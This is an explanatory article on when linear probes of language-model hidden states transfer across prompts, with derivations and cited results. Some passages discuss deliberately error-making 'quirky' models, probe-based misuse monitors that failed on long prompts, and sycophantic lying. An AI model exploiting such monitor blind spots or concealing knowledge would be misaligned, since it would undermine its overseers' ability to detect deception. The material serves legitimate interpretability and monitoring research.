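# Why a linear decoder trained in one context fails on language-model activations from another, and when it transfers

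## Linear decoders and what it means to reuse one in a new context

A linear decoder, or linear probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property might be whether a sentence is true, whether a request is malicious or how large a number is. Researchers train these decoders on labelled examples, and the decoders are often nearly perfect on new examples under the same prompt. Under a different prompt, the same decoder may perform at chance or worse, for example by calling most true sentences false. A second decoder trained from scratch under the new prompt often does well there, so the model's internal numbers still contain information about the property.

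### Hidden states and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Anyone training a decoder must first choose which of these vectors to use.

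Choosing the token is often easy. In these models a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) therefore uses the final token. Choosing the layer is harder, and researchers have tried several rules. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for hidden states that affect the model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a verdict. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacements had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt,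 where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark judged that the full stop's hidden state at layer 15 was the most likely to represent whether the statement is true.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead choose a layer by a statistical rule. They train a decoder at every layer and keep the earliest one whose margin over chance reaches 95% of the best layer's margin. They favor earlier layers because, in their experiments, decoders from middle layers transferred to new contexts better than decoders from late ones. Poulis and colleagues report results for all layers because different tasks peaked at different layers.

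### Training and scoring a decoder

The decoder consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by the matching weight, adds up the products to get a score w·h, and predicts "true" if the score exceeds the threshold. Geometrically, this projects h onto the direction of w, so any part of h perpendicular to w has no effect on the score.

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the mean hidden state of the false examples from the mean hidden state of the true examples, which gives w = μ₊ − μ₋. This vector points from the centre of the false examples to the centre of the true ones. Logistic regression, the more common method, models the probability of "true" as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

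Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions when the examples also vary in a second feature whose direction in the space of hidden states is not perpendicular to the direction of truth. Logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference from that feature. Marks and Tegmark show how to give the difference of means a similar tilt, but they recommend it only for test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When a decoder is reused, a correction fitted to the first context may be wrong in the new one.

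The method is older than today's language models. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced it on image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained each probe, a linear decoder, separately from the network so that probing did not change the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, but later layers can put that information in a form that a linear decoder can read more easily. A linear decoder's score therefore depends on how a network represents information as well as on whether the information is present.

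Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are two common measures of a decoder's performance. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the decoder labels correctly; with equal numbers of true and false examples, chance is 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so it can differ greatly from accuracy. Suppose two false sentences score 1 and 2, two true ones score 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.5. Accuracy and AUROC are both 1. If a new prompt adds 5 to every score, the decoder labels all four sentences true and accuracy drops to 0.5, but AUROC stays at 1 because the order is unchanged. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank true examples above false ones no better than chance. An AUROC near 0 means that the scores separate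 the classes very well, but false examples score higher than true ones.

### One sentence in three contexts

The context is the instruction, the template, the earlier conversation and everything else in the input except the item being judged. Poulis and colleagues compared a prompt containing only the item, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with one that places the item between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". The last token also changes from a full stop to a colon, so they repeated the test with both prompts ending in a full stop. The results were consistent in the layers where truth becomes decodable.

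In the third context, the sentence comes late in a role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this kind of setting in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using yes/no questions instead of statements. They replayed prepared conversations to Google's Gemma 3 model, including one in which the assistant discusses chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. At various points they inserted a question with its answer already filled in, and recorded the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No".

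Paris is in France in all three contexts, but the hidden state at the last token differs because the model computes it from all the preceding text as well. We need experiments to determine whether this difference affects a given decoder.

### The two-by-two test

The basic experiment places the same labelled items in two contexts, A and B. The experimenter trains one decoder in each context and tests each decoder in both, on items not used in training.

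| | Test in A | Test in B |
|---|---|---|
| Train in A | ordinary score in A | transfer from A to B |
| Train in B | transfer from B to A | ordinary score in B |

When a decoder moves from A to B, A is the source context and B the target context. The transfer gap is the accuracy in B of the decoder trained in B, minus the accuracy in B of the decoder brought from A. (The same subtraction works with AUROC.)

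The right-hand column compares the decoders from A and B on the same test data from B, so only the decoder changes. The top row compares how the decoder from A does on data from A and from B. If it does worse on B, it may be using the wrong direction there, or B may be a context in which no linear decoder would do well. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a decoder trained in B.

A measured case comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* They asked the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even, and made it fill in a five-line template ending in a verdict. The property to decode was how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" before it had written either, expressed as a difference of log-probabilities. Their second prompt set the same problem with different wording and line labels. Because the property is a number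 rather than a class, they fitted a linear regression and scored it by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. They report three of the four cells:

| | Test under original prompt | Test under reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Train under original prompt | 0.955 | 0.448 |
| Train under reworded prompt | not reported | 0.950 |

The 0.950 shows that a linear decoder can read the model's preference as well under the new prompt as under the old one, but with different weights. Rewording the prompt therefore did not blur or delay the preference, although the top row alone might suggest it did. The gap in correlation is about 0.5.

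Poulis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a change of task. A decoder trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the lists of five reached 0.82, so the first decoder's failure cannot be explained by the model being unable to do the counting.

If the decoder trained in the target context also fails, reusing the old decoder did not cause the failure. The information may be missing from the activations, or it may be there in a form that no linear decoder can use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, across several languages.

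The size of the gap between a decoder's scores in two contexts does not show what caused it. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a decoder trained under one prompt had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt, and 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt by further training. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so the drop alone does not show that the adaptation caused it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar confound. Removing the numbering from sentences cut the accuracy of frozen decoders from 20.6–28.9% to about 12%, but it also shortened the input and changed the position of every token.

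### Why reuse a decoder at all

Retraining a decoder in the new context works well, but it is often impossible because trustworthy labels exist in only one context. Mallen and colleagues designed an experiment to study this problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. The Alice prompts represent questions whose answers people can check, and the Bob prompts represent cases where the model's output is wrong and nobody can tell. A decoder trained on the Alice prompts is useful only if it still tracks the truth on the Bob prompts.

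Transfer often fails, but here it largely succeeded. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. The experimenters had the correct labels for Bob's contexts, so they could also train the reference decoder there. At the final layer, its AUROC was 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's, so fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers had barely affected how well a linear decoder could read the right ones.

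Monitoring is a second reason to use a decoder outside the context it was trained in. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes decoders that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A decoder costs very little to run because it uses hidden states the model has already computed while answering, whereas monitoring with a second language model could double the bill. But developers cannot train a decoder on every kind of input users send. Decoders trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost of training more than tenfold. Google has since put decoders informed by this work into Gemini, after redesigning them to handle long prompts.

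The third reason is interpretation. Calling a direction "the truth direction" implies that it means the same thing in other contexts, and the two-by-two test can show that it does not. Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality direction still sorted general science questions correctly during a role-play but reversed on questions about the role-play's subject. They warn against assuming that such a direction has a fixed meaning when checking what a model is doing.

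### The same test in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have met this problem in brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues called their version of the test cross-condition generalization performance, or CCGP. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that were learning when to release a button and when to hold it. Four images and two sets of rules made eight conditions, and the rules switched without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which set applied. To compute CCGP for the rule set, researchers train a linear decoder to tell the two sets apart in some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and test it in the remaining conditions. CCGP is the average test performance over all ways of dividing the conditions.

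Ordinary cross-validation is a much easier test of a decoder than cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). The decoder is trained on some trials from every condition and tested on new trials from those same conditions. As *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains, it only has to generalize across trials, while CCGP also requires it to generalize across conditions.

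High ordinary accuracy does not guarantee high CCGP. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder read the rule set from one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, while CCGP was at chance. In a neighbouring area, shortly before the image, ordinary accuracy was again about 0.9 and CCGP was about 0.8. Bernardi and colleagues explain the first pattern with an extreme hypothetical case in which each condition produces a firing pattern at a random location in a high-dimensional space. A plane that separates the two rule sets will then almost always exist, and a decoder trained on every condition will find it, but training on only half the conditions provides no information about where the other half lie.

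On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for the rule set fell in all three recorded areas, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) measures CCGP in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models on a text version of the task, with ordinary decoding accuracy as the baseline.

A property can therefore be perfectly decodable within each context even though no decoder trained in one context works in the others. Sometimes a shared decoder exists, but the data from a single context don't identify it. Zhang and colleagues' regression, for example, reached 0.947 under the reworded prompt when it was trained on three prompts together. In other cases, no shared decoder exists. Suppose hidden states have a single coordinate, with true sentences at +1 and false ones at −1 in context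 A, and the positions swapped in context B. Each context has a perfect decoder, but no single choice of weight and threshold works for both. For cases in between, *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that a transferred decoder's error depends on how nearly parallel the two contexts' true-minus-false directions are.

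## The geometry that decides whether a decoder transfers

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for a decoder's error when it moves from one context to another. The error depends on the angle between the two contexts' concept directions (the vectors from the mean false hidden state to the mean true one), the distance between those two means in the target context, and how widely the target's scores scatter. In their example, a decoder learns to tell squares from circles on red images and then has to do so on blue ones. The same algebra applies to true and false sentences under two prompts.

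### Deriving the error

Let v be the concept direction in the source context A, and u the concept direction in the target context B. The decoder w is the difference of means in A scaled to length 1, so w = v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Start by recentring B: subtract the midpoint of B's two class means from each of its hidden states. The class means lie u apart and their midpoint is now at zero, so the true sentences average +u/2 and the false ones −u/2. (If B has equal numbers of true and false sentences, the midpoint is just the mean of all its hidden states, and finding it takes no labels.)

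The decoder gives true sentences an average score of w·u/2. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between v and u, so w·u = α‖u‖. The average scores are therefore +α‖u‖/2 for true sentences and −α‖u‖/2 for false ones. The gap between them is α‖u‖, a fraction α of the gap ‖u‖ that a perfectly aligned decoder would give.

Individual sentences scatter around these averages. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within a class (not the logistic function of the same name), and suppose the scores follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. The decoder predicts "true" when the score is above 0. It misjudges a true sentence when the score falls more than α‖u‖/2 below average, which is α‖u‖/2σ standard deviations. The chance of that is Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. The false sentences are a mirror image, so the overall error is the same:

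error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ)

For a worked example, let σ = 1 in every direction and ‖u‖ = 4, so that ‖u‖/2σ = 2.

| Alignment α | Average score, true / false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 / −2 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | 84.1% |
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1 / +1 | 15.9% |

An α of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, yet it lowers accuracy by only 13.6 points. At −0.5 the decoder separates the classes as well as at 0.5 but reverses their labels.

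The derivation assumes a difference-of-means decoder, recentred target data, and roughly Gaussian scores with the same spread in both classes. The Gaussian assumption applies only to the scores, and it is more plausible because each score sums thousands of coordinates. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) checked it on three Llama and Qwen models in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a Gaussian, was within ±0.5 in 73% of their cases. The scores with unusually heavy tails came mostly from one dataset, on sycophantic lying. Yang and colleagues tested the whole formula on a deep network they trained on synthetic data, and the predicted error stayed close to the measured error as α changed during training.

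In real language models, α can be much smaller than in the worked example. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports average absolute cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13 between the concept directions of different hallucination datasets. A decoder can still transfer with such a small α if ‖u‖/2σ is large, because the formula multiplies the two. If that ratio is 10, an α of 0.1 is enough for 84.1% accuracy. In the same paper, the cosine and AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 across six transfers, which is a small sample.

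The cosine also ignores σ, the spread along the decoder, so two decoders with the same α can have different errors in the same target context. A cosine that accounts for the target's covariance therefore predicts transfer better. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

### A threshold in the wrong place

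Recentring requires data from B. Without it, the decoder keeps the threshold it learned in A, halfway between A's class means. If the midpoint of B's class means lies somewhere else, every score in B shifts by the same amount s, which is the distance between the two midpoints measured along w. True sentences now average s + α‖u‖/2 and false ones s − α‖u‖/2, while the threshold stays at 0. With equal numbers of each,

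accuracy ≈ ½Φ((α‖u‖/2 + s)/σ) + ½Φ((α‖u‖/2 − s)/σ)

In the worked example with α = 1, moving the target's mean along the decoder by 2, half the distance between the classes, lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 75%. True sentences now average 4, and the decoder still classifies almost all of them correctly. False sentences average 0, exactly on the threshold, so it misclassifies half of them. If the mean moves by 4, the decoder classifies nearly everything as true and accuracy falls to 51.1%.

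AUROC does not change at all, because the shift adds the same s to every score and so leaves their order alone. The difference between a random true sentence's score and a random false one's is itself Gaussian, with mean α‖u‖ and standard deviation √2σ, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. This gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(α‖u‖/√2σ)

which is a textbook result that Ying and colleagues use in their own proofs. There is no s in it. In the example AUROC is 0.998 both before and after the shift.

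Two researchers could therefore test the same decoder on the same data and disagree about whether it transferred, because one correctly reports 75% accuracy and the other correctly reports an AUROC of 0.998. When the threshold is in the right place, accuracy and AUROC both depend on the same ratio, α‖u‖/σ, so either can be calculated from the other using the two formulas. An AUROC of 0.998 means the decoder could reach 97.7% accuracy, and any shortfall from that is due to a misplaced threshold.

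The conversion works well on data from Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto's *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). They trained decoders on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions written in textbook style. On new questions in the same style, the average AUROC was 0.775. The formulas convert that to an accuracy of 70.3%, which matches the measured average, so the threshold lost no accuracy on average when the style stayed the same.

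They then had another language model rewrite the same questions as patients' questions, clinical notes and informal chat. AUROC fell by only 0.095 on average, so the decoder kept most of its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. But the best cutoff for the decoder's predicted probability that an answer is correct varied widely with style, from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model. Some of this variation will be chance, since each style had only 200 test statements, but no single cutoff could have suited all four styles.

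Researchers can remove the threshold from the comparison by subtracting each context's own mean before testing, so that any remaining loss must come from the directions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) does this for decoders that read the contents of simulated scenes from DINOv3, a vision model, in two visual styles. When decoders trained on one style were tested on the other, their predictions for the positions of animals in the scenes still correlated with the true positions at about 0.76. With an untrained copy of the network, the correlation was zero or negative.

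### Only movement along the decoder matters

The shift s is a projection onto w, so a new prompt can move the hidden states a long way without affecting the decoder, provided the movement is perpendicular to w. The same applies to anything else the new context adds.

Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026), in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, use this idea to explain transfer between three kinds of speech in brain recordings. One participant spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined speaking them, and the researchers trained a linear decoder on each condition to reconstruct the sound. They suppose that imagined speech contains only planning activity P, that mimed speech adds articulation (P + A), and that speaking aloud adds sensory feedback as well (P + A + S). Applying the decoder G from mimed speech to speech aloud gives

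G(P + A + S) = G(P + A) + G(S)

The first term is the decoder's output on mimed speech, so the extra feedback can affect the output only through G(S). If the feedback activity is perpendicular to every direction the decoder uses, G(S) is zero. The measurements fit this account. The decoder trained on mimed speech did equally well on speech aloud and worse on imagined speech, which lacks the articulation it had learned to use. But Maghsoudi and colleagues did not measure P, A and S separately, and all the data come from one person, so the decomposition remains a hypothesis.

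An added component that overlaps w can harm a true/false decoder in several ways. If the component is the same for every sentence, it shifts the threshold. If it varies between sentences independently of truth, it increases σ. If it differs between true and false sentences, it changes u and therefore the alignment.

### Telling the failures apart

The formulas include every quantity that can cause a failure, so we can use them to predict what each failure looks like. The table below uses the worked example and changes one thing in B at a time. The threshold is at the midpoint of B's class means in every row except the second. The last column gives the accuracy of a new difference-of-means decoder trained in B.

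| What changes in B | Accuracy of A's decoder | AUROC of A's decoder | Accuracy of B's own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Threshold moves (s = 2) | 75% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Direction turns (α = 0.5) | 84.1% | 0.921 | 97.7% |
| Direction reverses (α = −0.5) | 15.9% | 0.079 | 97.7% |
| Signal shrinks (‖u‖ = 2) | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| Noise grows (σ = 2) | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% |
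| Information is absent (‖u‖ = 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

A shifted threshold is the only failure that lowers accuracy without changing AUROC. It also makes the decoder label either too many sentences true or too many false.

A turned direction, a shrunken signal and greater noise can all lower the AUROC and accuracy of A's decoder on B by the same amount, because both metrics depend only on the ratio α‖u‖/σ. If a decoder trained on B does much better than A's, the information is still there in another direction, which distinguishes a turned direction from the other two causes. Directions turn when hidden states contain features that depend jointly on truth and the context. The raw scores distinguish a shrunken signal from greater noise. In the table, the class averages move in to ±1 when the signal shrinks, but stay at ±2 with twice the scatter when the noise grows.

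If noise grows only along A's decoder, the concept direction can appear to have turned when it hasn't. A new decoder fitted by logistic regression can then tilt away from the noise and do well, even though the concept directions are still parallel. Measuring α directly distinguishes the two cases but requires labelled data from B.

A reversed direction is the only failure in the table that brings AUROC below 0.5. A shift cannot. If the classes have equal sizes and spreads, a shift also cannot bring accuracy below 50%, because however far the scores move, the share of true sentences above the threshold is at least as large as the share of false ones.

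Accuracy near 50% is the hardest result to interpret because it has several possible causes. The information may be absent, or the new concept direction may be perpendicular to the old one, in which case a decoder trained on B does well. The threshold may have moved so far that the decoder labels everything true. The direction may also have reversed while the threshold moved. For example, with α = −1 and s = 4, true sentences have an average score of 2 and false ones 6. The decoder labels almost everything true, and its accuracy of 48.9% looks like chance, but its AUROC is 0.002, which means it almost always scores false sentences higher than true ones.

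These signatures help diagnose the transfer failure on the reworded parity prompt of Zhang and colleagues. A new decoder did far better than the transferred one, so the activations still contained the information. The score was a correlation, which, like AUROC, ignores a constant shift, so a moved threshold can't explain the failure either. The remaining explanations are that the direction turned or that the noise along the old direction grew.

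### Why A to B differs from B to A

The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so α cannot explain why a decoder transfers better one way than the other. Poor alignment impairs transfer both ways. Mishra and colleagues found poor transfer both ways between a set of American medical exam questions and a set of Indian ones. Decoders trained on the American questions had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60 on the Indian ones, and transfer the other way reached only 0.607.

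But they also cite work in which decoders trained on long-form answers transferred to short ones and not the reverse. The formula allows for this because ‖u‖ and σ both belong to the target. Suppose four coordinates carry truth in B, and in each of them the true and false means are 2 apart. In A only the first of the four carries it. Then u = (2, 2, 2, 2), with length 4, and v = (2, 0, 0, 0), with length 2. Their alignment is 0.5. With a spread of 1 in every direction in both contexts, the two-by-two test gives:

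| | Test in A | Test in B |
|---|---|---|
| Train in A | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Train in B | 69.1% | 97.7% |

The decoder trained in A reads one useful coordinate, which works equally well in B. The decoder trained in B averages four coordinates, three of which add only noise in A. Transfer from A to B is therefore 15 points better than transfer from B to A. The transfer gaps differ much less, at 13.6 points from A to B and 15.0 points from B to A. Comparing only along the top row can mislead, because A's decoder appears to lose nothing there.

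Neuroscientists have long seen such asymmetries in brain scans and sometimes explained them with theories of how the brain organises concepts. For example, Eger and colleagues found that number decoders transferred from digits to dots but not from dots to digits. They proposed that only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots had also learned to respond to digits, much as A uses only one of B's four coordinates above.

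van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that nothing so elaborate is necessary. They simulated two sets of brain scans with identical underlying patterns and different amounts of noise. Transfer was better from the noisier set to the cleaner one, by more than 10 points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one and above 0.4 in the other. This may seem backwards, since noisy training data should give a poor decoder. But training averages over many examples (here 16 scans per class), which reduces the noise in w, while each test example carries its noise in full. When the informative part of one simulated pattern was a subset of the other's, as with A and B above, asymmetry appeared even with equal noise.

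The speech recordings show a similar asymmetry. On a test of whether the reconstruction identifies the right sentence, where chance is 0, the decoder trained on imagined speech scored 0.08 on mimed speech, while the decoder trained on mimed speech scored −0.01 on imagined speech. This could be because imagined speech contains only some of the components of mimed speech, or because the recordings of imagined speech were noisier. The asymmetry alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

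### Logistic regression and the difference of means

The derivation used the difference of means, but most researchers use logistic regression, which chooses a different decoder. For any decoder w of length 1, the same steps give an error of Φ(−w·u/2σ), so the error depends on how far apart B's classes are along w, relative to their scatter.

According to Ying and colleagues, logistic regression behaves much like Fisher's linear discriminant, which sets w proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of hidden states within each class. Fisher's discriminant has the largest ratio of separation to scatter of any linear decoder in the context it was trained on. It achieves this partly by using coordinates that carry no information about truth but whose noise is correlated with the noise in coordinates that do.

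Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. True sentences average +2 and false ones −2 on the first coordinate, and both average 0 on the second. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate and is 97.7% accurate. If the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8 in the source context, Fisher's method subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the noise variance and raises accuracy to 99.96%.

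In the target context the means are unchanged, so α is still 1, but the noise correlation is −0.8. The subtraction now adds noise, and the accuracy of Fisher's decoder falls to 87.9%, while the difference-of-means decoder stays at 97.7%. If the correlation had stayed at 0.8, Fisher's decoder would still have been more accurate. Which method transfers better therefore depends on whether the target context preserves the noise correlations as well as the concept direction.

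In the medical data, the difference of means transferred somewhat better than logistic regression, losing an average of 0.075 AUROC across the new writing styles, compared with 0.095. On clinical notes, the hardest style for the decoders, its AUROC was 0.070 higher. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on large weights in logistic regression, which they think tied that decoder too closely to the textbook style. That explanation is doubtful, because with balanced classes a heavier penalty pushes logistic regression towards the difference of means. Noise correlations that differ between textbook prose and clinical shorthand seem a more likely cause, though the experiment did not test for them.

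## Features that combine the property with the context

A concept direction changes between contexts when hidden states contain a feature that depends on both truth and context. The simplest such feature is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose every sentence begins with "Alice:" or "Bob:". The XOR of "the sentence is true" and "Bob is speaking" is on for Alice's true sentences and Bob's false ones.

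Among Alice's sentences, this feature is on for every true sentence and off for every false one. A decoder trained only on Alice therefore cannot distinguish it from truth, and more sentences from Alice would not help, because the two features have the same value on all of them.

The table below gives each kind of sentence three coordinates. The first two are +1 for on and −1 for off, and the third is their product, which encodes the same XOR.

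| Sentence | Truth | Speaker | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, true | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Alice, false | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bob, true | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bob, false | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The difference of means for Alice is (2, 0, 2), so the decoder gives equal weight to truth and the interaction. Alice's true sentences score 4 and her false ones −4. All of Bob's sentences score 0, because his truth and interaction coordinates cancel. A decoder trained on Bob would have weights (2, 0, −2) and separate his sentences perfectly.

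### Splitting the class means into parts

Yang and colleagues use an expansion that does this for any set of hidden states. Let s be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let c be +1 in context A and −1 in context B. We can write the four class means as

mean(s, c) = m + s·S + c·C + sc·SC

Here m is the average of all four means. The property part S is the effect of truth that both contexts share, and the context part C is the effect of context that true and false sentences share. The interaction part SC (one vector, not a product) is what remains. The four means determine these four vectors, so the expansion always exists and is unique.

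Subtracting the false mean from the true one in each context gives the two concept directions:

v = 2(S + SC) in A, and u = 2(S − SC) in B

C cancels in both, but it still moves the midpoint between the classes by 2C from one context to the other, so it can put the threshold in the wrong place. Recentring removes C but doesn't change SC.

The dot product of S + SC and S − SC is ‖S‖² − ‖SC‖². The two concept directions therefore point broadly the same way if the property part is longer, and broadly opposite ways if the interaction part is longer. If S and SC are also perpendicular, v and u have the same length and the alignment is

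α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖SC‖²/‖S‖²

Continuing the earlier example, with ‖u‖/2σ = 2 and recentred data:

| Interaction strength relative to property, ‖SC‖/‖S‖ | ν | α | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 88.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | −0.6 | 11.5% |

A weak interaction does little harm because α depends on the square of the strength ratio. An interaction a quarter as strong as the property lowers the decoder's score by less than two points.

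The table keeps the distance between the classes fixed. If we instead keep S fixed and add an interaction of equal strength, the classes move further apart within each context. Accuracy in A rises from 97.7% to 99.8%, while accuracy on transfer to B falls to 50%. The same feature can therefore raise accuracy in the source context and prevent transfer.

Any difference between two concept directions shows up as an interaction, whatever produced it, so an interaction part need not be an XOR that the model computes. In the earlier example of asymmetric transfer, four coordinates carried truth in B and only the first carried it in A. The expansion gives S = (1, ½, ½, ½) and SC = (0, −½, −½, −½), although each coordinate either carries truth in a given context or doesn't. Because these two vectors are not perpendicular, the short formula gives an α of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.5.

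### XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) first made this argument about language models. The post grew out of a disagreement with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had suggested that if linear decoders can read two features from a model's hidden states, they can often read the XOR of the two, even when the model has no obvious use for it.

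Marks found this hard to believe, partly because it seemed to imply that decoders never transfer, and in practice many do. If truth had an equally strong XOR with every combination of the other features in the hidden states, changing any one of those features would reverse half of the XORs. α would then be 0, and every decoder would fail after even a trivial change of context.

Marks ran experiments, expecting to refute Shah. The experiments used about 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand.", and a similar number of negated ones, such as "The city of Turin is not in Italy." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained a logistic regression on 80% of the statements, using LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 hidden states at the final full stop, and tested it on the rest.

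The decoders read XORs almost perfectly, including the XOR of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement contains 'not'", which Marks had chosen because it seemed useless. Marks then centred the activations for plain and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's mean. After that, no linear decoder could tell whether a statement contained "not", but decoders could still read the XOR of "not" with the speaker and with truth. This matches the expansion, because recentring removes C but leaves SC.

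A linear decoder can reach 75% accuracy on "a XOR b" without reading the XOR itself, because "a or b" agrees with it in three of the four cases. Marks therefore repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Decoders could still read whether "Alice" was present and whether "not" was present, but they did no better than 75% on the XOR of the two. The XORs in the real model therefore depend on what it learned in training.

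Features that combine the property with the context may not be present in every model. One reader tried to reproduce the result with a different model, using product reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. The reader got above 90% for the speaker and for the review's sentiment, but at most 75% for the XOR of the two, and described these results as preliminary.

The transfer tests were less alarming than the XOR results. A truth decoder trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did poorly on negated ones. By the formula above, the interaction between truth and speaker must be weak compared with truth, and the interaction between truth and negation must be much stronger. That a decoder can read an XOR is therefore little evidence about transfer, because a decoder can read even a very weak feature if there is little noise along its direction.

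Marks also looked at principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Negation appeared in the first component and the speaker in the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. This supports the view that XORs are weaker than the features they combine, although this XOR does not involve truth.

### The dispute over how much this matters

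Shah was less surprised by the results and less worried, arguing in replies to the post that basic features are generally stronger than features derived from them, so a decoder will mostly follow the basic one. For example, if the truth feature is twice as strong as its XOR with the context, every sentence might still fall on the right side of the threshold, but with a smaller margin.

This depends on how well separated the classes are. With ‖u‖/2σ = 2, the table above gives an accuracy of 88.5% for that ratio, a loss of nine points. If ‖u‖/2σ were 5, accuracy would be 99.9%, and Shah would be right for practical purposes.

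Marks granted that XORs are probably weaker but thought the problem remained to some degree. One reason to agree is that contexts usually differ in many ways at once, and weak interactions add up. Suppose truth interacts separately with ten features of the context, and each interaction is a quarter as strong as truth and perpendicular to the rest. If m of the ten features change between training and testing, the same algebra gives

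α = (1 + (10 − 2m)/16) / (1 + 10/16)

| Features changed, m | α | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 89.1% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 67.8% |

Marks says that a decoder's performance usually declines gradually as the new context becomes less like the training context. If XORs of every order were equally strong, the smallest change in context would reduce performance as much as the largest. The gradual decline therefore favours Shah's view that the interactions are weak, though it doesn't show that they are harmless.

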